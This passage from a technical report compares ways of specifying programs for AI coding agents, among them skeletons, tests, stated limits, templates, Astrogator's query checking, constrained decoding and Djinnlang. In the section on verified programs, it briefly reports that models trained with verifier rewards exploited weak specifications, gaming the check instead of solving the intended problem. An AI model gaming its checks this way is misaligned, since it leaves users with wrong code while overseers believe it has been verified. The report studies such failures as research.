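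Golatkar and colleagues therefore propose that users give the agent a skeleton as well as tests. A skeleton is a structural specification written as code. It declares the modules, data types and functions, and leaves the function bodies for the agent to write.

### Why the number of tests depends on the design

Their model starts with *H*, the set of all programs the agent might write, and the goal set *G*, the programs the user would accept. A skeleton *S* restricts the agent to *H*<sub>S</sub>, the programs with that structure. A set of tests *D* then eliminates every program that gives a wrong answer. The chance of success is the total probability of the remaining acceptable programs divided by the total probability of all remaining programs. The aim is to find how many tests the user needs to raise this chance above a target such as 95%.

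Theorem 2.1 shows that two skeletons can allow the same number of programs but need very different numbers of tests. Suppose a lamp has three switches and should be on when an odd number of them are up. The switches have eight settings, from 000 to 111.

- **Skeleton A** computes the right answer but has room for one exception, a setting other than 000 at which the lamp does the opposite. This allows eight programs: one without an exception and seven with one.
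- **Skeleton B** watches some of the switches and turns the lamp on when an odd number of those are up. This also allows eight programs, one for each choice of switches, and only the program that watches all three is correct.

Suppose the user tests each switch alone, with the settings 100, 010 and 001. The lamp should come on each time.

| Settings tested | Programs left under A | Programs left under B |
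|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 7 | 4 |
| 100, 010 | 6 | 2 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 5 | 1 |
| all except 000 | 1 | 1 |

Under B, the test 100 eliminates every program that ignores the first switch, which is half of them. The other two tests each halve the number again, so three tests are enough. Under A, a test eliminates only the program whose exception is at the setting it checks, so the user needs seven tests. After the same three tests, five programs remain under A: the correct one and those with exceptions at 110, 101, 011 and 111. If all eight were equally likely at the start, the chance that the agent has written the correct one is 1 in 5. With 20 switches, B needs 20 tests and A needs 1,048,575.

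In this model, even well-chosen tests steer the agent towards A instead of B. If the agent is equally likely to choose either skeleton, the three tests leave five programs from A and one from B. The probability that the agent used A rises from 1/2 to 5/6 because the tests eliminate fewer programs from A. Two of the six remaining programs are correct, so the chance of success is 1/3.

These figures depend on the assumption that all programs with the same skeleton are equally likely. A real model would rarely give a lamp an arbitrary exception, so it might well write the correct program under A without any tests. The theorem proves that structure can make a very large difference, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary software.

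### Testing the parts separately

A skeleton also gives the user more places to test. Suppose a function must reject every ten-bit code because the account is closed. It processes the code in ten stages, each of which reads one bit and passes one bit to the next stage. In a faulty version, each stage checks its own bit and passes on whether every bit so far has matched, so the function accepts exactly one code. A user who sees only the final answer may have to try all 1,024 codes to find the fault. If the skeleton exposes the stages, each stage has only four possible combinations of inputs, so 40 tests cover them all.

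Theorem 2.2 generalises this to a program of *n* stages, which needs 2ⁿ tests if tested as a whole and 4*n* if its stages are tested separately. The counts differ because one mismatch makes all later stages irrelevant to the answer. Golatkar and colleagues point out that if every stage instead passes on any change in the bit it receives, *n* + 1 tests of the whole program are enough, or 11 in this example.

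Testing parts separately also reduces wasted work when the agent makes mistakes. Suppose a program has five functions and the agent gets each one right half the time. If it must rewrite the whole program whenever any function fails, it needs 2⁵ = 32 attempts at the whole program on average. If it can check and rewrite each function alone, it needs about ten attempts at single functions. This calculation assumes that each function has a reliable check and that the functions work together once each is correct. The skeletons in the experiments contained informal contracts, which a model can misjudge.

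### Requirements that outputs do not reveal

Some requirements do not affect a program's outputs. Suppose three quarters of the working login services an agent might write hash passwords with Argon2, and the rest use unsalted MD5, which is unacceptable. All of them accept right passwords and reject wrong ones, so they all pass any test of those outputs, and adding more such tests cannot raise the chance of getting an acceptable service above 3/4. Golatkar and colleagues prove more generally that tests of outputs cannot change the relative odds among programs with the right outputs, even if only some of those programs are acceptable.

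*Skeleton Coding* concludes that a user in this position can improve the odds only by specifying the skeleton. That is true in the paper's model, where the only alternative is to supply more input-output examples. But the user could also write "password hashes are salted and slow" and then inspect the stored hashes. That requirement isn't an input-output example, and it isn't a skeleton because it doesn't specify modules or functions. The paper is therefore a stronger challenge to relying on tests than to stating properties.

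### What the experiments compared

Each experiment started with a finished program. Golatkar and colleagues produced specifications from it, hid the program, and asked an agent to rebuild it from a task description and one specification. They illustrate the main types with an imaginary lending library:

| Type | What it says about the library |
|---|---|
| task description only | users can lend copies of a title and ask how many are left |
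| concrete behaviours | if there are 5 copies of "poems" and 2 are lent, 3 are available |
| behavioural tests | the same examples as executable tests |
| design document | a prose description of the components and data |
| function stubs | the classes, their data and the signature of each function |
| local contracts | the stubs, plus: a successful loan reduces the title's entry in `_available` |
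| global invariants | all this, plus: available and lent copies always add up to the number owned |

The last four are structural. The four models were GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B. The programs came from three sets: 35 problems from SCBench, 13 real Python libraries under new names from SDDBench, and 20 command-line tools and similar programs from ProgramBench. In ProgramBench, the agent could run the original program on any input.

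| Benchmark | Tests passed with the task description | Tests passed with the best structural specification |
|---|---|---|
| SCBench | 72% | 89% |
| SDDBench | 29.0% | 74.2% |
| ProgramBench | 64.0% | 73.7% |

On SCBench and SDDBench, behavioural specifications raised the pass rate by at most 9.4 percentage points. On ProgramBench, agents did better with a skeleton even though they could in principle discover all of the original program's behaviour. An agent with a skeleton and 20 runs of the original beat agents that received up to 160 selected examples and no skeleton.

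The form of the structural information also mattered. On nine of the programs, the researchers expanded a prose description of the architecture in stages until the input was four to seven times as long. Pass rates rose from 61% to 71% on SCBench and from 40.1% to 52.8% on SDDBench, but remained below those for the best code-like skeleton of the same programs.

Smaller models benefited greatly. Global invariants raised Luna's pass rate from 67% to 90% on SCBench and from 21.1% to 79.5% on SDDBench. This put Luna about 5 to 8 points behind Sol's best scores, at roughly one fifteenth of the implementation cost on SCBench and one twenty-sixth on SDDBench. These costs exclude producing the specification, which could be most of the work for a user without a finished program.

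### Whether the skeletons gave away the solution

Someone who extracts a skeleton from a working program already has the solution. The skeleton shows which functions the solution needs and where it keeps its data, and the contracts describe what each function does. A user starting a new project has to invent all this and may do it badly.

The tests and examples also came from the hidden programs, so every specification gave the agents some help. But skeletons may have helped unusually much on SDDBench, where the researchers scored each attempt with the original library's own tests, which call functions by their exact names. A skeleton lists these names, while a general description may omit some, which could explain part of the low 29.0%. The libraries are also public, and Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen them in training, so keeping the original function names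 could help a model recall the code.

ProgramBench gives better evidence, because the agents could run the original to see how it behaved. The improvement there was smaller, just under 10 points. Even that may come partly from the contracts, which describe behaviour the agent would otherwise have to discover.

One experiment used a skeleton that didn't come from the hidden source code. Sol worked through eight rounds of repairs on ProgramBench tasks, receiving new failing tests between rounds, and in one version it had to maintain its own skeleton. With the skeleton, it ran the original program 32% less often but had a similar error rate, so the skeleton saved effort without clearly improving accuracy. None of the experiments used skeletons that people had written before the program existed. None used deliberately poor skeletons either, although Theorem 2.1 implies that choosing the wrong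 structure can do great harm.

The research comes from a group at AWS, which also offers Kiro, a coding tool built around written specifications. AWS benefits if developers believe detailed specifications are worth writing, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the research with skeletons written in advance.

### Stating a limit and leaving the algorithm open

A memory limit is another requirement that you can't check from a program's answers. In *Substrate-Aware AI Agents*, Agrawal (2026) tested whether stating a limit is enough to change the program's design. The task was to read 8,000 rows of 1,024 numbers, each row representing a point, and add up the distances between all pairs of points. A simple program builds a full table of distances, which takes 256 million bytes, but a program that works in blocks gets the same answer with much less memory.

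Three models each wrote five programs from the task description alone, and five more from the same description plus two lines setting a memory limit of 128 MB and a time limit of ten seconds. Agrawal did not suggest an algorithm. In a later round, the stated memory limit was 96 MB. The table shows how many programs gave the right answer within the limit, and the average peak memory in mebibytes (MiB), which are about 5% larger than megabytes.

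| Model | Within 128 MiB, no limit stated | Within 128 MiB, 128 MB stated | Within 96 MiB, 96 MB stated | Average memory in the three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 256, 108, 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 119, 65, 61 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 452, 158, 118 |

The models met the limit in different ways, as a property specification is meant to allow. Some programs used smaller blocks, while others stored numbers in a more compact format, reused memory, or skipped half the table because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

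None of the five Claude programs written for 128 MB would have fit in 96 MiB, which suggests that Claude designed for the stated figure rather than minimizing memory use. A user who needs a safety margin should therefore state a lower limit. The time limit was too generous to test anything, since the programs averaged about a second or less even without it.

Gemini's results show that stating a limit does not guarantee compliance. Here the limit is easy to enforce, because anyone can run the program, measure its memory use and reject it if it uses too much. One of Claude's programs also failed because it used a feature missing from the installed version of Python. The prompt had not mentioned the version, so compatibility with it was another unstated property.

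Agrawal's experiment contradicts the idea that users need a skeleton to control properties that a program's output doesn't reveal. However, it tested only one short numerical task, and the models evidently knew standard ways to save memory in such a calculation. Stating a property is enough only if the model can find a design that satisfies it, and the SpecFS researchers found that models needed explicit algorithms and locking rules for harder operating-system functions.

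### Adding behavioural rules

Structure can't help much if the user has left out the rules the program must follow. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, studied this with 72 people who had taken a course in writing requirements. Each used ChatGPT-4o to write a Python function that either suggested meeting times or decided whether a set of resource requests could be met. The task descriptions were deliberately vague. For example, one said meetings had to respect "typical working hours" without saying what those were.

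Onagh and Nayebi divided the participants into three groups of 24. One group started straight away. Another first had to complete a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria. The third had to complete a longer template that also covered invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for choosing between equally good results. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on every program.

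| Specification | Average failures | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21.54 | 35% |
| short template | 19.67 | 40% |
| long template | 11.38 | 66% |

The long template nearly halved the failures, while the short one made little difference. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. A simple comparison of the three groups shows a clear statistical difference. In a more careful model that adjusts for the task, the long template again roughly halved failures, but the result was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). The experiment is good but not conclusive evidence that the long template helped.

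Invariant failures fell most, from 92.71% of the relevant tests with no specification to 31.46% with the long template. Onagh and Nayebi also report that programs did better when the specification included invariants or forbidden behaviour, and worse when it included acceptance criteria. They suggest that acceptance criteria may be more common in specifications for harder problems. A simpler explanation is that the printed long template has no heading for acceptance criteria, so specifications that include them mostly come from people who used the short template. For the same reason, the study can't separate the effect of writing invariants from the effect of the rest of the long template.

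Part of the benefit may come from thinking about the problem before asking for code, since participants with the long template mentioned only 60% of their specified items in their prompts. They also underestimated their program's pass rate by about 22 percentage points, while people without a specification overestimated it by about 23.

All the rules in this experiment were behavioural, yet they helped far more than the behavioural specifications in *Skeleton Coding*, most likely because they supplied different information. In *Skeleton Coding*, the task description already explained the program's features, and the added examples filled in particular cases. The description of the meeting task left out whole rules that the hidden tests checked. The task also required just one function, which has little internal structure to specify.

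### When more detail does not help

Golatkar and colleagues also found that a specification can contain too much. When they added correct but overly detailed contracts to their best skeletons, pass rates fell, especially for the smaller models. True information about the desired program should help on average if a model simply discards every program that conflicts with its prompt. Models don't work this way, and the extra text may distract them from more important parts.

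In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) instead made prompts less precise. They used the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, which have very short descriptions, and 1,055 from LiveCodeBench, which are longer puzzles from programming competitions. For each problem, a separate model made up to three altered versions: one with vaguer words and names, one with a single constraint removed, and one with typing and formatting errors. Ten models then attempted the original and altered versions, with the tests unchanged.

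| Change to the prompt | Average effect on HumanEval | Average effect on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| constraint removed | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
| vaguer words and names | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| typing and formatting errors | −1.5 points | −0.4 points |

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. Each detail usually appears only once in a HumanEval description, so removing it leaves the model to guess. LiveCodeBench problems often repeat the same information across the prose, constraints, input formats and worked examples, so a model can recover a missing detail from the rest.

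The small average changes on LiveCodeBench combine larger gains and losses. After the researchers removed a constraint, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54 problems it had failed before and failed 69 it had solved. One problem asks for the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network without returning to the start. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest route between two cities. In the sample, the roads total 9 and the longest route is 7, which gives 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. A model instead subtracted the longest single road, which is 4, and got 14. When the researchers deleted the line limiting road lengths to 10⁹, it produced the correct program. They suggest that the large number and a warning about overflow had led the model to use the wrong method.

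Akli and colleagues found 47 such improvements in which at least two models did better and none did worse, and they take this as evidence that something in the original wording was misleading. But coincidence could explain many of them. If each model's improvements had fallen on problems at random, about 58 problems would have improved in at least two models after vaguer wording, and 69 did. After a constraint was removed, the expected number was about 31 and the actual number was 27. Some problems are also close to the limit of what several models can do, so almost any change in the prompt might affect the results. Akli and colleagues call their study exploratory and say that controlled experiments would have to confirm the causes.

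Removing a line from a specification does not always leave a choice open. Of the 27 problems on which at least two models improved after a deletion, 20 had lost a limit on a value or a size. In a programming puzzle, such a limit is usually a precondition on the inputs, so deleting it requires the program to handle more inputs. These cases suggest that a stated limit on inputs can occasionally lead a model to a poor algorithm. They do not show that leaving out requirements helps.

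### Code that several agents must combine

A single agent can choose any internal structure as long as it uses it consistently, but agents that write parts of the same program separately must all choose the same one. If one agent stores user accounts in a list and another expects a dictionary indexed by username, their code will fail when combined, even if each part is sensible alone.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, measured this on 51 Python classes. Either a single agent wrote the whole class, or two agents each wrote half the functions without seeing the other's work and a program joined the halves. One of the two was told to always use lists, and the other to always use dictionaries. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average share of tests passed as the specification became less detailed.

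| What the agents received | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| the same without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| simplified descriptions that name no data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| function signatures only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The comparison favours the single agent because it could also see the constructor, the code that sets up the class's data. Chacón Sartori therefore ran another experiment in which the pair could see it too. Averaged over the four levels of detail, the single agent passed 72.3% of tests and the pair passed 56.6%, so the hidden constructor explains only part of the gap.

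Chacón Sartori takes the remaining gap as evidence that separate agents struggle to coordinate even when they share the constructor. However, the two agents still had opposite instructions about lists and dictionaries, and one of these instructions often contradicted the code they were given. The experiment had no condition in which two agents worked without such instructions, so it can't show how large the problem would be in ordinary use.

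The results also give only limited support to Chacón Sartori's advice to name the data structures. Removing the examples lowered the pair's score by 15.2 points, while the next step, which removed the data structures and edge cases, lowered it by 6.5. When the experiment was repeated with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the drops were 24.4 and 4.9 points. Examples of behaviour, which *Skeleton Coding* found to be of little use, helped more here than naming the data structures did. They may have helped because an example can show the form of a function's result.

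In a further test on 53 classes, another agent had to combine two incompatible halves of each class. With only the function signatures, it reached 52.7%, and adding a report of the conflicts between the halves didn't improve this. With the full specification, it reached 88.9%, about the same as a single agent. That specification was enough for one agent to write the class from scratch, so the merging agent may have repaired the halves or largely replaced them.

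### A specification without a design

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, recommends almost the opposite of a skeleton. He suggests that a specification should describe what a program does but not how, and that a sentence naming a data structure or library is probably too detailed.

Monperrus's demonstration used a 926-word specification, written by a language model, for a simple coding agent. It covers the agent's command-line options, how it calls tools, and how it responds to errors. Claude Code wrote the agent as a single Python file with no manual corrections. Monperrus then gave the new agent the same specification, and it wrote another version of itself. He checked both versions by hand and judged that they met the specification.

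This shows that a short description without a design can be enough for a small, familiar kind of program. Monperrus reports only one sequence of two programs and no test suite, so the result doesn't establish how reliably this works. The second version also depended on the language model that the new agent called, so it is not independent evidence that the specification was complete. He mentions a much larger specification, about 34,900 words for the software company StrongDM's Attractor, but says checking becomes harder at that size.

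Monperrus also suggests finding accidental gaps in a specification by giving it to two independent models and comparing what their programs do. Where the programs differ, the specification has left a choice open, and its author can decide whether that was intentional. The comparison will miss any choice that both models make in the same way.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

"Detail" meant something different in each study, and so did the choices a model had to make without it.

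| Experiment | What the additional detail specified | What a model had to guess without it |
|---|---|---|
| programs rebuilt from skeletons | modules, data, signatures, contracts | the organisation of a large program, and some of its behaviour |
| distance calculation | limits on memory and time | whether memory mattered |
| developers' templates | rules about behaviour | what the user wanted |
| altered puzzles | one constraint or more exact words | often nothing, because other text said the same |
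| classes written by two agents | descriptions, examples, data structures | what the other agent would do |

Monperrus and Golatkar et al. can therefore both be right about data structures. An agent writing a single file can choose its own data structures and use them throughout. In a large library, the choice affects many functions and edge cases, and when several agents divide the work, someone has to choose for all of them. The two studies also defined success differently. Monperrus accepted any program that met his specification, while *Skeleton Coding* required the program to match a particular original on many tests, which makes knowing the original's design more useful.

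Onagh and Nayebi's findings are also compatible with those on altered puzzles. Their participants supplied rules that appeared nowhere else, but many of the lines removed from LiveCodeBench repeated or limited something the model could find elsewhere in the prompt. The vibe-coding experiment fits this pattern too, since the detailed instructions that made security worse did not state the missing security rule.

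Differences between models explain less than one might expect. Most of the models in the puzzle study were small or several years old. But its two strongest, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, each lost 9.7 points on HumanEval when a constraint was missing, not much less than the average of 11.8. Capability matters more when the model has to find a design itself. Luna gained more than 50 points from a skeleton on SDDBench, and Monperrus reports that earlier and smaller models could not build a working agent from his specification.

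The studies don't compare the hours spent on a list of required properties with the hours spent on a skeleton that a person designed beforehand, for the same agents and the same large programs. That comparison would be the most useful one for someone deciding which to write.

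## Checking that a formal specification says what was meant: Astrogator

Suppose a user wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, but the specification requires only that no number in the result be smaller than the one before it. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A verifier can correctly prove that it does so for every input. The example of property-based testing in *The Specification Spectrum*, a post on computer scientist Benjamin Livshits's blog, has the same gap, because it tries many random lists but checks only the order of each result.

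The missing condition is that the result contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For the list 3, 1, 3, the two conditions together allow only 1, 3, 3. The extra condition rules out the useless programs and still leaves the programmer free to choose the algorithm.

### Verified programs that do the wrong thing

Training can make a model good at finding gaps in a specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source models to write Dafny programs, rewarding them when the verifier accepted the result. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the programs exploited weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and trained again, this time letting the model revise its program after seeing the verifier's errors.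 The pass rate then rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because both the tasks and the training had changed, the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result came from exploiting gaps.

A program can also pass a verifier when nobody has stated what it should return. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues rebuilt a 2025 system that generates Python programs by way of Dafny and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately written specification. For the programs without a postcondition, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but nothing about whether the answers were right.

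The example in the model's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model wasn't cheating by leaving one out. The 1.9% is also a harsh measure, because a postcondition such as "the result is twice *x*" is meaningful without referring to anything else. A postcondition that does refer to a separate condition is worthless if that condition is always true.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system gives a better idea of how often a weak specification lets a wrong program through. In their example of a weak specification, "maximum" only has to return a result of at least zero, so a program may return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Their system requires every component to have a postcondition tied to a separate specification, but 11.48% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 14.82% on another. Some of these failures may have other causes, such as a faulty test, and a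 failure doesn't show that the model exploited a weak specification.

The risk is greater when a model writes both the specification and the program, because the proof then covers only what the model stated. *ExVerus* (2026) describes a collection of machine-made verification tasks in which many conditions were true of any program. The researchers used a language model to filter these out and kept 67 tasks.

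### Breaking a program on purpose

One way to find a gap is to introduce a bug into a correct program and check whether the program still satisfies the specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes MutDafny, a tool that does this for Dafny. Under the sorting specification that requires only order, a program that drops the last item would still verify, which exposes the missing condition. A program that sorts in descending order would fail because the specification already covers order.

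Simple rules or a language model can introduce the errors. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes up to five altered versions of each program using rules such as swapping plus and minus, and uses a model to add subtler bugs when the rules are not enough. *SpecRL* (2026) alters the outputs instead, and scores a specification by the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

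An alteration that the specification still accepts may indicate a gap, but doesn't prove there is one. Changing "less than" to "at most" in a sorting function for integers, for example, may leave every result the same. The method can also penalise freedom that the author wanted. If a search may return any position of a repeated value, an altered program that returns a different permitted position is counted as wrong, although the specification is right to accept it. Nor does a perfect score prove that a specification is complete. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) counts a postcondition as complete if it distinguishes every altered program tested from the original, but calls this a proxy because nobody can try every alteration.

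Finding that a specification differs from what was meant doesn't always show how to fix it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a model-written specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The program verifies, but the postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so "a" may become "Q". The precondition also excludes valid inputs such as "+". A repair has to strengthen the postcondition and weaken the precondition.

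All these methods must start from a correct program, or at least correct examples. Someone asking for a program usually has neither, and can only say whether a specification matches what they meant.

### One request in Astrogator

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a checker based on that fact. It checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring servers. An Ansible program runs on one machine, the controller, and sends commands to the servers it manages.

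One of their 21 tasks is "Copy the file /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt". It passes through four stages.

1. **Request.** The sentence has at least three meanings. The file could go from one place to another on the server, from the controller to the server, or from the server to the controller. Councilman and colleagues meant the first. When they gave a similar request to six language models, all six wrote code only for the second.
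2. **Formal query.** The user sees a precise version in near-English and confirms or corrects it. Following the form of their published queries, it would be `copy file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The word `remote` means the server, so the ambiguity is gone.
3. **Translation.** Astrogator translates both the query and the generated program into a common notation, the State Calculus. It describes a machine by the things that exist on it, such as files and users, and by their attributes, such as a file's owner and contents.
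4. **Comparison.** Astrogator works out what each version requires of the machine beforehand and what it changes, using symbols for anything unknown. The program passes if it makes every change in the query and its requirements do not contradict the query's.

A correct program for this task could contain the following step:

```yaml
- ansible.builtin.copy:
    src: /scratch/file.txt
    dest: /home/user/data.txt
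    remote_src: true
```

Without the last line, Ansible takes the file from the controller. A user who doesn't know Ansible would be unlikely to notice the difference, but could notice the wrong word in the query.

The query language also hides details that the user might get wrong. A user can write "install numpy", and a hand-made knowledge base supplies the package name, which on Debian is `python3-numpy`. If the query contained the package name, the user would have to know whether it was right.

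A query never covers everything a program might assume or do. A program that clones a code repository may first install the tool Git, or may assume that Git is already there, and a user might accept either. Astrogator therefore allows assumptions and actions that the query doesn't mention, and it can list them so that the user can reject any that are wrong.

### What happened to 1,260 programs

Councilman and colleagues asked six models for ten programs per task, which gave 1,260 programs. They tested nearly all of them on virtual machines running Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, and checked the rest by hand. Only 334 of the 1,260 programs were correct. The models were GPT-4 and five small open ones, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

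| | Astrogator accepted | Astrogator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| correct programs (334) | 277 (82.9%) | 57 (17.1%) |
| incorrect programs (926) | 70 (7.6%) | 856 (92.4%) |

Of the 57 correct programs that Astrogator rejected, 18 used features it does not support, half of them shell commands. The other 39 did something in a valid way that the researchers had not allowed for. For example, Astrogator expected the line `LC_ALL=C` to set an environment variable and rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which works just as well. The specification was too narrow here and unintentionally ruled out a valid implementation.

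Of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted, 61 would have met the query under an extra assumption that was false on the test machines. Seven took an unwanted extra action. One task was to create a file if it did not exist, and some programs overwrote the file when it did. The query did not specify what should happen in that case, and Astrogator treated the overwriting as a permitted extra action. The last two involved an unsupported feature and an apparently undocumented behaviour of Ansible.

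The file-copying task accounts for 49 of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted. None of the task's 60 programs was correct. Although the query specified where to copy from, Astrogator accepted programs that copied from the controller instead, because they would give the right result if the controller happened to have an identical file. Overall, 80% of accepted programs were correct (277 of 347), far above the 27% of all programs that were correct. Without the file-copying task, the figure for accepted programs would have been 93% (277 of 298).

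Astrogator's output includes the assumption about the controller's file, and a user who read it could have rejected the program. The evaluation skipped this review and accepted every assumption automatically. The models also received only the ambiguous requests, not the formal queries. Giving them the queries might have prevented many of the mistakes.

The researchers wrote the queries themselves, although they expect a language model to draft them in future. The 83% and 92% therefore measure how well Astrogator compares a program with a correct query. They don't show whether an ordinary user would spot a wrong query, which matters more because Astrogator relies on the user to do so.

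### People who accept every change

Livshits doubts that users would notice when a specification doesn't say what they meant. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), he points out that people who write software by prompting a model tend to "accept all changes" by default. A system that asks them to confirm specifications and settle ambiguities needs more attention than they tend to give, and he expects the user to become its weakest part.

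His second example, ARC, checks statements against written policies that a language model has translated into logic. ARC is very rarely wrong when it approves a statement, with a soundness above 99%, but it recognises only 15.6% of valid statements. Many of the others may go to human reviewers, who may respond to the extra work by approving everything.

Livshits reports no measurements of how people review queries. Reading one line about copying a file is also much easier than reading a program, so habits formed on long code changes may not carry over. But Astrogator's evaluation shows that if a user had the right query and accepted every assumption without reading it, about one accepted program in five would be wrong.

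He is no more confident in using one model to check another's code. Serious vulnerabilities often depend on a long chain of unusual conditions, so a model that searches for attacks and finds none may have missed some that an attacker with a better model or more time could find. Training a model to prefer secure code can also leave vulnerabilities. He cites a method that raised one model's share of secure programs from 59% to 92%, so 8% were still insecure.

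He instead proposes applying hard constraints while the model generates the code, so that it cannot produce a program that breaks them and nobody has to review anything.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding filters the tokens before this pick by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scaling up the others so that they again add up to one.

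Suppose a model is writing the login function and has just written `log.info(`. To keep the example small, suppose it has three options.

| Next item | Probability before the filter | After a filter that forbids `pw` |
|---|---|---|
| the variable `form` | 60% | 67% |
| a fixed message | 30% | 33% |
| the variable `pw` | 10% | 0% |

The filter works well for rules about syntax, because an extra closing bracket is wrong whatever comes next. Many security rules are harder to apply to half a program. Suppose a model is writing a page that displays visitors' comments, and the program so far is:

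```python
comment = request["comment"]
page = render(comment)
```

If the comment contains code and the page includes it unchanged, other visitors' browsers will run that code. Whether this happens depends on `render`, which the model may not have written yet. A filter that stops the model here would forbid many safe programs, but letting the model continue leaves open whether the program is safe. Schneider's monitors had a similar limit, since they could halt a run only when what had already happened was unacceptable.

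Livshits favours diffusion models because they draft the whole program and revise it in several passes, so a checker can examine a complete function or program between passes. He also argues that most security fixes are local, often one or two lines inside a single function, so a constraint could add a bounds check to each array access or clean each string before it goes into a web page. He offers no experiment to support this proposal. *The Specification Spectrum* says that nobody quite knows how well constrained decoding will work at scale.

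### Whether hard constraints avoid the problem

The filter in the table always enforces its rule, but the rule is the wrong one, and the password still gets into the log. The rule forbids the variable `pw`, which makes the model more likely to choose `form`, and `form` contains the password. A rule that every string must be cleaned before it enters a web page can fail in the same way, because the cleaning that makes a comment safe in a paragraph does not make it safe as a link address.

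Somebody therefore still has to write the right specification, but it doesn't have to be the user. A specialist can define safe handling of web text once, and millions of programs can follow that definition, much as Vulcan's restricted language secures memory safety for every heuristic written in it. Livshits's argument seems strong for rules of this kind. The need to escape outside text is a typical hidden security rule in vibe-coded applications, and a constraint would enforce it even if neither the user nor the model thought of it.

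It is much weaker for choices that depend on what a particular user wants. No specialist can decide in advance whether `/scratch/file.txt` means the file on the server or the one on the controller. Fixes within one function are also the easier part of the problem. Rules about who may see which record, or which countries data may enter, involve many parts of a system and differ between companies, so someone has to ask the user about them. *The Specification Spectrum* concedes that a flawless formal specification of a real application is often harder to write than the application.

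### Specifications that allow only one answer

A language can also refuse specifications that leave something open. In *Djinnlang* (2026), Henniger, Chong and Amin present a language in which people write only specifications, and a model writes the code together with a proof. Before anyone can run a function, the model must also prove two things about its specification. Let pre(*x*) mean that *x* is a permitted input and *q*(*x*, *o*) that the specification accepts *o* as the output for *x*:

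- **Unambiguity:** if pre(*x*), *q*(*x*, *o*₁) and *q*(*x*, *o*₂) all hold, then *o*₁ = *o*₂.
- **Existence:** if pre(*x*) holds, then some *o* satisfies *q*(*x*, *o*).

The sorting specification that requires only order fails the test of unambiguity because it accepts both the empty list and 1, 2, 3 as results for 3, 1, 2. It passes once the author adds that the result must be a rearrangement of the input. If the task is to sort customers by age, the specification fails again because two customers of the same age could appear in either order, so the author has to choose a rule for ties.

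The existence test reveals a gap in this report's opening definition of "maximum" as a member of the list that no other member exceeds. An empty list has no members, so the proof that a maximum exists fails until the author excludes empty lists or says what to return for them.

These tests find choices the author forgot, but not choices the author made wrongly. For example, "always return 0" is unambiguous even if the author meant something else. Henniger and colleagues therefore advise authors to state the same thing in several ways, so that a mistake in one line contradicts another. In their specification for printing a number, mistakenly writing `% 100` instead of `% 10` would conflict with a redundant line requiring every character to be a digit. They wrote Djinnlang's translator in 4,088 lines of Djinnlang, and failed proofs exposed four real errors in the draft. Repetition helps less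 if the author has misunderstood the task, because every version will contain the same misunderstanding.

Djinnlang still leaves the choice of algorithm open, so speed can vary widely between implementations. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each implemented three specifications, including a Sudoku solver, and proved every obligation. After one round of optimisation, Claude's solver took 0.13 seconds on the hardest puzzles and Astra's took 47.8 seconds. Claude's work on the three programs would have cost $1,026 at list prices, and Astra's $47. A user who cares about speed has to ask for it separately, and the language can't yet express a limit on running time. It also doesn't protect against programs whose running time reveals a secret.

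Forbidding open choices in the output prevents a program from using them to leak secrets, a security benefit that the builders of seL4 also relied on. But it removes freedom the author may have wanted. A finished function cannot be a search that may return any matching position, so the author has to specify which position to return even if it doesn't matter. The specification also has to include the exact text of every error message.

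Henniger and colleagues would like to relax the rule for cases like these, including the wording of error messages and the choice between equivalent library calls. Free choice of wording in error messages could leak secrets, because a malicious implementation could use one wording when a secret bit is 0 and another when it is 1. Jaeger and Hardin give a similar example, in which the order of a list of accounts gave away a password. A safer relaxation would let the model choose the wording but require it to be the same whatever the secret is.

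### Knowledge that nobody writes down

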